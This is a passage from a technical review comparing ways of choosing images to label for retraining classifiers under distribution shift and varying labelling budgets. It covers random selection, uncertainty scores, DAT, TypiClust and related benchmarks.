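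The constant share of corrected mistakes is puzzling, though. It means that adding about 125 labels to the 60,000 old ones removed nearly three quarters of LeNet-5's mistakes on ordinary digits. In the 2022 experiment by Hu and colleagues, a LeNet-5 network gained only about a tenth of a point from all 10,000 images in an ordinary pool. As in the DeepGD experiments, most of the gain in the newer comparison probably comes from the additional training, which all the methods share, rather than from the chosen images.

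Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods changes little between kinds of shift, so developers need not choose a different method for each. The evidence supports this for finding mistakes and estimating accuracy. For retraining, they varied the kind of shift but not the amount, since half of every shifted pool was ordinary data.

### The amount of shift

Hu and colleagues did vary the labelling budget, in the same 2022 experiment that compared the retraining recipes. For each mixture of ordinary and altered images, they tested 192 combinations of six image networks, eight kinds of alteration and four budgets. The table shows how often each method gave the highest accuracy after combined retraining, measured on a separate test set similar to the pool. Cross-entropy sampling (CES) tries to pick a set with the same distribution as the whole pool.

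| Altered share of the pool | Random | CES | Surprise adequacy | MCP | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 47 | 21 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 80% | 75 | 43 | 29 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 | 33 | 45 | 40 | 23 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 | 8 | 42 | 66 | 60 |
| 0% | 18 | 25 | 19 | 42 | 47 | 41 |

Random selection wins most often when at least 70 percent of the pool is altered, and almost never when 10 to 30 percent is. The uncertainty scores show the opposite pattern. A tester who knows roughly how unfamiliar the pool is could use this to choose a method, although the counts don't show how large the winning margins were.

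The advantage of random selection on heavily altered pools also comes mostly from the two simpler datasets. On a fully altered pool, random selection won 39 of 64 cases on MNIST and 35 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 16 on CIFAR-10, where the Gini score won 14 and CES 15. The uncertainty scores did about as well as random selection there even when most of the pool was altered.

The two comparisons disagree about MCP. In the 2022 experiment, MCP performed best in more cases than any other method when half the pool was altered. On a pool with half its digits corrupted, Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.75 points for MCP, less than for either uncertainty score. They tested on the images left in the pool, which puts MCP at a disadvantage because it selects many images that the classifier gets wrong. The budgets also differ, with up to 200 images in one comparison and up to 1,000 in the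 other. The 2022 result is the better guide to MCP's effect on new images because it comes from a separate test set and five repetitions.

### Treating familiar and unfamiliar images differently

Hu and colleagues designed DAT, short for distribution-aware test selection, to work at both ends of this range. It has four steps:

1. A detector gives each pool image a score for how unfamiliar it is. Images above a threshold $\delta$ count as unfamiliar.
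2. The budget is split between the two groups, with at most a share $\delta$ for familiar images.
3. From the familiar images, DAT takes those with the highest Gini scores.
4. From the unfamiliar images, it draws 1,000 random sets and keeps the one whose predicted classes best match the mixture of classes predicted for the test set.

The matching in step 4 addresses a weakness of uncertainty scores, which select classes less evenly than random selection does. Hu and colleagues counted how many images of each class every method selected and computed the variance of these counts, which is low when the classes are evenly represented. The variance averaged 181 for random selection, 252 for MCP, 352 for the Gini score and 381 for entropy. The imbalance was greatest on fully altered pools, where the classifier's outputs are least reliable.

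In the comparison that included DAT, DAT won an average of 61 of the 192 cases across all mixtures, while MCP, the Gini score and entropy each won about 26. DAT did best on heavily altered pools, winning 86 cases when 80 percent of the images were altered.

DAT's lead over random selection is smaller than Hu and colleagues suggest. They name random selection as the worst method, but they rely on a row of totals that does not match the counts for the individual datasets. Those counts put random selection second on fully altered pools, with 51 wins against DAT's 66. On MNIST, random selection had 22 wins and DAT had 23. The setting of $\delta$ may explain this near tie. It was 0.01 for MNIST, so with a budget of 200, DAT could use at most two labels on familiar images. The rest went to a random set with balanced classes.

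An ablation that removes DAT's detector supports this reading. Without it, DAT chooses a random set with balanced classes from the whole pool, and it still won about 49 cases on average, compared with 61 for the full method. Balancing the classes thus seems to matter more than telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

DAT also has two advantages in these tests that a team facing an unknown shift could not have in advance. Hu and colleagues trained the detector on copies of the training images altered in the same eight ways as the pool, and they found good values of $\delta$ by experiment. In the later tests by Zhang and colleagues, DAT gained slightly less than random selection on the EMNIST pool (5.88 points against 5.97) and clearly less on adversarial digits (34.5 against 38.3).

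### Photographs and newer classifiers

The most realistic test of DAT used iWildCam, a set of photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras and sorted into 182 categories. Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a much larger network than LeNet, on photographs from one group of cameras. They took the pool and the test images from other cameras, so the shift was natural and the whole pool was unfamiliar to the network. They selected 3, 5 or 10 percent of a pool of 10,000 images, and repeated the experiment with two weaker networks trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 images.

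DAT had the largest gain in every case. On average, its gain was 1.6 points higher than random selection's, 8.6 higher than the Gini score's and 9.3 higher than entropy's. The uncertainty scores did much worse than random selection on the two weaker networks, which had accuracies of 33 and 36 percent before retraining. On the fully trained network, which started at 71 percent, the Gini score also did well. DAT's detector learned from an additional 20,000 photographs from the new cameras, which needed no animal labels but which a team would have to collect.

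More recent comparisons use newer classifiers but cover only part of the question. Li and colleagues compared their method with 22 others. For ImageNet-100 they used DeiT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Among the competing methods, margin, entropy and a method tested on only half the cases tied for the best average rank, 5.8. The Gini score ranked 6.3 on average, DATIS without its redundancy step 7.9 and ATS 9.2. On ordinary ImageNet-100 images, ATS had an APFD of 82.6, compared with 86.9 for the Gini score. Simple scores have thus kept up with most newer methods at finding mistakes on a modern network, but Li and colleagues did not retrain any classifier.

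The MetaSel comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not measure retraining gains either. Their later comparison did, but it had no purely random baseline. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to have combined large photographs, a modern classifier, retraining and random selection. The iWildCam experiment from 2022 comes closest, but it used ResNet-50, which was not a new design even then.

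### Why finding mistakes and improving the classifier come apart

Ma and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers should be retrained on the images they are least sure about, because these are the most informative. In their tests, selecting images by uncertainty gave up to 80 percent more gain than random selection on one dataset and up to 29 percent more on another. Later comparisons show that this holds only under some conditions.

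One condition for uncertainty to beat random selection is that the images worth learning from are a minority of the pool. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 digits are rotated, and the classifier is unsure about most of the rotated ones. A random selection of 200 images would include about 20 rotated digits, whereas the Gini score might pick 150. The classifier would learn far more from the second set, and the images that reveal its mistakes are also the ones that improve it. If nine tenths of the digits were rotated, random selection would include about 180 of them out of a possible 200. Selecting by uncertainty could then gain very little, and it could make the set worse by favouring a few classes. Hu and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. They say that altered images stand out as uncertain in a mostly familiar pool, while the classifier needs a representative sample when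 the pool is mostly unfamiliar.

If the pool contains almost no unfamiliar images, a method can also find most of the classifier's mistakes without improving its accuracy much. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary images, so there is little accuracy to gain, at most 1.3 percentage points for LeNet-5 on the ordinary digits.

The kind of mistake chosen for retraining also affects accuracy. *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (2021) compared ways of choosing mispredicted images to retrain a LeNet-5 on MNIST and a DenseNet-121, a larger network, on CIFAR-10. Taking into account how far the images lay from the training data gave an accuracy 10.05 percent higher than ignoring this distance. Retraining only on mistakes from outside the training distribution lowered accuracy by 54.62 percent on average. All these sets had perfect detection rates, because they contained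 only mispredicted images, but they affected the classifiers very differently.

Labelling an image of a seven that the network misread improves accuracy on new images only to the extent that the network then reads similar sevens correctly. Labelling a hundred mistakes of a rare kind may therefore improve accuracy less than labelling ten of a common kind, even though a detection rate counts every mistake equally. Random selection finds few mistakes, but it finds the common kinds in proportion to how often they occur.

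A single method may still be good at both revealing faults and choosing data for retraining. *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which introduced DATIS, reports that DATIS beat 15 other methods at both tasks on eight combinations of data and network. After ranking the images, DATIS removes those that probably reveal the same fault as an image it has already chosen. In the replication by Weiss and Tonella, selecting by plain uncertainty scores also improved classifiers more than random selection did on pools that mixed ordinary and corrupted images, but by at most 1.5 points.

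## How the number of labels changes which method works

Whether uncertainty scores beat random selection depends on the number of labels as well as the makeup of the pool. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that a classifier learns most from typical, easy-to-classify images when it has few labels, and from unusual images when it has many. They define the budget as every label the classifier has learned from, old and new, so developers who add 200 labels to 60,000 have a budget of 60,200.

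### Why easy images come first

Their argument rests on a simplified model. They split all images into an easy region and a hard region and assume that labels in one region teach the classifier nothing about the other. Let $E(x)$ be the error in the easy region after $x$ labels there, and let a label in the hard region be worth only a fraction $\alpha$ of one in the easy region. If a share $p$ of all images is easy, and the training set has $m_1$ easy and $m_2$ hard images, the total error is

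$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

In their example, 80 percent of the images are easy, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $E(x) = e^{-x}$. One unit of $x$ is the number of labels that cuts the easy region's error to about 37 percent of its previous value. Random selection of $m$ units puts $0.8m$ in the easy region and $0.2m$ in the hard one. Additional labels then lower the total error at a rate of $0.8e^{-0.8m}$ per unit if they go to the easy region and $0.02e^{-0.02m}$ per unit if they go to the hard region.

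| Units labelled so far ($m$) | Benefit of more easy labels | Benefit of more hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| 4.7 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

At $m = 1$, an extra label in the easy region helps 18 times as much as one in the hard region. At $m = 10$, the classifier has almost finished learning the easy region, so an extra label in the hard region helps about 60 times as much as one in the easy region. The two benefits are equal at $m = \ln 40 / 0.78$, or about 4.7.

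Hacohen and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such switch whenever the error falls exponentially. But the order depends on easy images being common. If fewer than about 9 percent of the images in this example were easy, it would be better to start with the hard ones.

The model does not predict how many labels a real network needs before the switch, and Hacohen and colleagues leave that question open. Its assumption of separate regions is also too strict, because when Zhang and colleagues retrained a classifier on one cluster of mistakes, it also corrected some mistakes in other clusters.

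### Choosing typical images

The model seems to suggest labelling the images the classifier is most certain about. But a network trained on a handful of images is a poor judge of its own certainty, a difficulty that active learning researchers call the cold start problem. Hacohen and colleagues therefore replace certainty with typicality, which they define as one divided by the average distance from an image to its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space. Their method, TypiClust, has three steps:

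1. Train a feature extractor on the pool without using any labels, or take a pretrained one.
2. Cluster the feature vectors into as many groups as there are labelled images plus images to choose. With 10 labelled images and 10 to choose, this makes 20 groups, so at least 10 contain no labelled image.
3. Take the largest groups without a labelled image and pick the most typical image from each.

TypiClust picks typical images, which lie at the centre of their groups, whereas core-set selection tends to pick images at the edge. For the feature values 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the greedy core-set method picks 0 and 10. TypiClust would form the groups {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} and pick 1 and 9, whose average distance to the rest of their group is 1, compared with 1.5 for 0 and 10. The clustering also helps avoid picking several similar images.

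TypiClust is a black-box method because it doesn't use the classifier's outputs or weights. It does need a list of the images that already have labels.

### Results with a handful of labels

Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several subsets of ImageNet, adding an average of one or five labels per class in each of five rounds. The competing methods, including maximum probability, margin, entropy, core-set selection and BADGE, all did about as well as random selection or worse, while TypiClust did far better. It still did better than them when it started from a random set of labelled images, as they did.

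Clustering and typicality are both necessary. Picking a random image or the least typical image from each cluster gave lower accuracy, as did picking the most typical images without clustering.

In semi-supervised learning, the classifier trains on the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones. With 10 labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, a classifier trained this way reached 93.2 percent accuracy, an improvement of 39.4 percent over random selection. This is partly because 10 random images miss about 3.5 of the 10 classes on average, and the classifier cannot learn the name of a class without a labelled example. TypiClust also beat a random selection that contained equal numbers from every class, so missing classes explain only part of the improvement.

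Inaccurate scores do not seem to be the only reason uncertainty sampling fails with few labels. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and using its margins to choose images for a new network that started with 10 labels. Choosing the images with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. However, the images that are hardest for a fully trained network may not be the hardest for a network trained on few labels.

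### Earlier comparisons with random selection

*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) compared random selection with four methods, including entropy and core-set selection, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiments started with 5,000 labels and added 2,500 at a time up to 20,000.

The results depended on whether the network was trained with data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Without augmentation, the best method beat random selection by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, accuracy rose for every method, and the selection methods were within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, some methods did worse than random selection.

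Semi-supervised learning improved accuracy much more than selection did. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it almost matched the accuracy that the selection methods reached with 20,000 labels and ordinary training. Combining it with the best selection method added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but the same combination did no better than random selection on CIFAR-100.

Mittal and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, adding 250 labels at a time on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. No selection method consistently beat random selection, and semi-supervised learning with random labels did best. They suspect that selection makes the labelled images unrepresentative, and that this harms the classifier more than the informative images help it. TypiClust, which appeared three years later, avoids this problem by selecting representative images.

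*Deep Active Learning* (Gashi, Deng and Elezi, 2024) is often less negative. Gashi and colleagues started with 1,000 labels on each CIFAR dataset, added 1,000 at a time, and trained a network from scratch after each addition, with five trials per method. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of random selection, in percentage points.

| Labels | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, core-set | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, core-set |
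|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +1.4 | −2.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 5,000 | +2.5 | −0.2 | −2.3 | +1.4 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 20,000 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

On CIFAR-100, entropy does worse than random selection at first and better later, as Hacohen and colleagues would expect. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, it is ahead from the first selection. The number of labels per class does not explain the switch across all the datasets. A threshold of perhaps 100 would fit these two, but not the others. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about 100 classes, entropy is already more than 5 points ahead with 2,000 labels, or about 20 per class.

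Gashi and colleagues recommend entropy as the default because no other single-network method clearly beat it. Oddly, their "variation ratio" finished 2.6 points behind entropy on CIFAR-10 and level with random selection. This score is one minus the largest probability, which makes it the same as the maximum-probability score, and Weiss and Tonella found no meaningful difference between that score and entropy. Small differences could add up over 19 rounds of selection, but a gap this large suggests that something else differed between the runs.

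The entropy results also depend partly on random sampling. They match those of a version that first draws 10,000 random images from the pool and then selects the 1,000 with the highest entropy. Without the random draw, entropy did only as well as random selection at 2,000 labels, but the draw made no difference after about 6,000 labels.

Drawing images at random before selecting by entropy mattered far more when the pool contained duplicates. Gashi and colleagues made a pool with five copies of every CIFAR-10 image, so plain entropy could select the same image five times. With 5,000 labels, plain entropy reached 55.8 percent accuracy, random selection reached 81.0 percent, and entropy after a random draw reached 82.8 percent.

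They also tested entropy with semi-supervised learning, where it beat random selection by 0.5 to 0.7 points with 500 to 4,000 labels. This is weak evidence for entropy, because it was already 1.3 points ahead with the first 250 labels, before it had chosen any images.

### Starting from pretrained image models

Many recent benchmarks train only a new final layer instead of the whole classifier. The rest is a large network pretrained on other images, with its weights kept fixed. *Cleaning the Pool* (2025), for example, uses three such networks to compare random selection with eight other methods. The pretrained network already produces good features, so a few labels give much higher accuracy than they would if the whole classifier were trained.

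Selecting typical images still has an advantage when the classifier starts from good pretrained features. *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model* (2026) tested selection on ImageNet with 1 to 10 labels per class, using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. It introduces SALVES, which learns from other labelling tasks to estimate the value of a selection. SALVES averaged about 64.9 percent accuracy, 1.8 points ahead of TypiClust, the strongest existing method.

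Random selection averaged 58.8 percent, about 4 points less than TypiClust. But selecting equal numbers at random from each class averaged 62.4 percent, within a point of TypiClust. Most of TypiClust's lead on ImageNet could come from covering the classes more evenly. Nobody can balance the classes exactly before the images have labels, so a method that comes close without labels is still useful.

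Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, add a middle stage to the argument about small and large budgets. They start from a known upper limit on a classifier's error, which is the sum of four terms:

- the error on the labelled images
- the difference between the labelled images and the whole population
- the complexity of the classifier
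- a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows

They measure a stand-in for each term as labels accumulate and look for when a different term becomes the largest. On CIFAR-100, selecting typical images worked best up to about 5,000 labels, by about 2 points. Methods that cover the feature space, such as core-set selection, did best from about 5,000 to 25,000 labels, and uncertainty did best after that. The switches came at fewer labels on CIFAR-10 and with pretrained features. The results of Gashi and colleagues fit this loosely, since core-set selection beat entropy on CIFAR-100 from 2,000 to 12,000 labels.

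Experiments support the three stages better than proof does. Machnio and colleagues prove only that the largest term can change in some sequences of selections, and they assume that their stand-ins for the terms rank them correctly.

Other benchmarks differ on which method is best overall. *BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites one that favours BADGE and another, covering images, text and tables, that favours margin. In its own experiments with pretrained networks, no method was best throughout.

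The BoSS procedure measures how much accuracy a better choice of images could add. It has several existing methods propose batches, trains a new final layer on each batch with its true labels, and keeps the batch that improves accuracy most. It can't be used in practice because it needs the labels in advance. The existing methods were noticeably less accurate than BoSS, especially on large datasets with many classes.

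Some researchers have tried to build one method that works for every labelling budget. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) combine uncertainty with coverage of the pool and shift smoothly from one to the other. They report that it matches or beats the best alternatives in nearly all their tests. *BAL*, by Li and colleagues, did well with both few and many labels. With 80 percent of the images labelled, it matched a network trained on the full dataset, while the best earlier method was 0.74 percent worse.

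### From 50 to 200 extra labels

Zhang and colleagues also ranked their 15 methods at different budgets, but over a much narrower range. Between 50 and 200 labels, the rankings for finding mistakes and estimating accuracy were mostly stable, but those for retraining were not. The standard-deviation measure rose from last place to first, as its average gain went from 0.89 to 4.76 points. Geometric diversity also moved up, while the Gini score, entropy and the neuron coverage measures moved down.

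Zhang and colleagues explain that a varied set represents the pool better as it grows, and they recommend diversity measures when the labelling budget is large. The size of the rise needs another explanation. In two of the malware settings, retraining on the apps chosen by the standard-deviation measure lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average across the four budgets. If all of that loss came at 50 labels, accuracy there would have fallen by about 56 points in each setting. That would lower the average over all 30 settings by 3.7 points, which is nearly the entire rise.

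This is an extreme case, and the paper does not list the gains at each budget for each setting. But a collapse at small budgets is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues found that retraining on only the new data suited malware best, and 50 apps are very few to train on alone. The standard-deviation measure gained 3.24 points on average over the four budgets, so it must have averaged about 3.7 at the two middle budgets. Most of the rise therefore came soon after 50 labels, which is also what would happen if more data prevented a collapse.

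The digits show no such dramatic change, since the standard-deviation measure's average gain on ordinary MNIST images was close to random selection's. The measure also no longer ranked first with more labels. When Zhang and colleagues gave one film-review classifier between 500 and 1,000 labels, the average gains were 4.9 points for geometric diversity, 4.5 for random selection, 3.6 for entropy, 3.4 for the Gini score and 1.4 for the standard-deviation measure.

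The Gini score and entropy fell partly because Zhang and colleagues tested on the images left over after selection. With a larger budget, an uncertainty score removes more of the classifier's mistakes from that pool, so its highest possible gain shrinks. This cannot explain why neuron coverage, which finds few mistakes, also fell.

### Adding 200 labels to 60,000

The two bodies of research appear to conflict. A digit classifier trained on 60,000 images has seen about 6,000 per class, far more than the handful that Hacohen and colleagues consider a small budget. Selecting images by uncertainty should therefore work well, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the Gini score and entropy usually improved such classifiers less than random selection did.

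Some of the conflict arises because testing on the leftover pool puts uncertainty scores at a disadvantage. When Weiss and Tonella tested on separate images, the scores beat random selection on shifted data, as expected from the argument about large budgets.

Distribution shift probably accounts for more. If the training set has no blurred digits, the classifier is close to a cold start on them, however many sharp digits it was trained on. Labelling a representative sample of blurred digits may then improve it more than labelling the ones it is least certain about, which fits the success of random selection on heavily altered pools.

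Hu and colleagues' experiment on wildlife photographs comes closest to a direct test. The uncertainty scores did much worse than random selection on the two weaker networks, which were trained on only about 5 to 11 images per category, but the Gini score did well on the fully trained network. The pool was the same, so the difference comes from how much each network had already learned.

Of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare, PACE, which they recommend for retraining, is the most similar to TypiClust, since it clusters the pool and picks representatives. TypiClust would need adapting for a classifier with 60,000 old labels, because it requires more clusters than there are labelled images and the published version uses at most 500 or 1,000. An alternative would be to cluster only the unfamiliar images, which Hacohen and colleagues did not test.

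Batch size had little effect in the experiments by Gashi and colleagues. Smaller batches let the classifier rescore the pool more often, but they did not reliably help. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels in total, selecting by entropy gave 80.3 percent accuracy with batches of 500, 81.3 percent with batches of 1,000 and 79.6 percent with batches of 2,000. They suggest that small batches contain only the hardest images and bias the network towards them. Repeated images within a batch are a bigger problem, as the pool with five copies of each image showed.

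Whether a network is retrained from scratch or from its old weights matters mainly when labels are scarce. Active learning researchers often train a new network after each batch of labels, while test selection researchers usually continue from the old weights. Gashi and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, choosing images by entropy. Training from scratch was 3.8 points better with 3,000 labels, but the difference was below half a point from 7,000 labels onwards and zero at 20,000.
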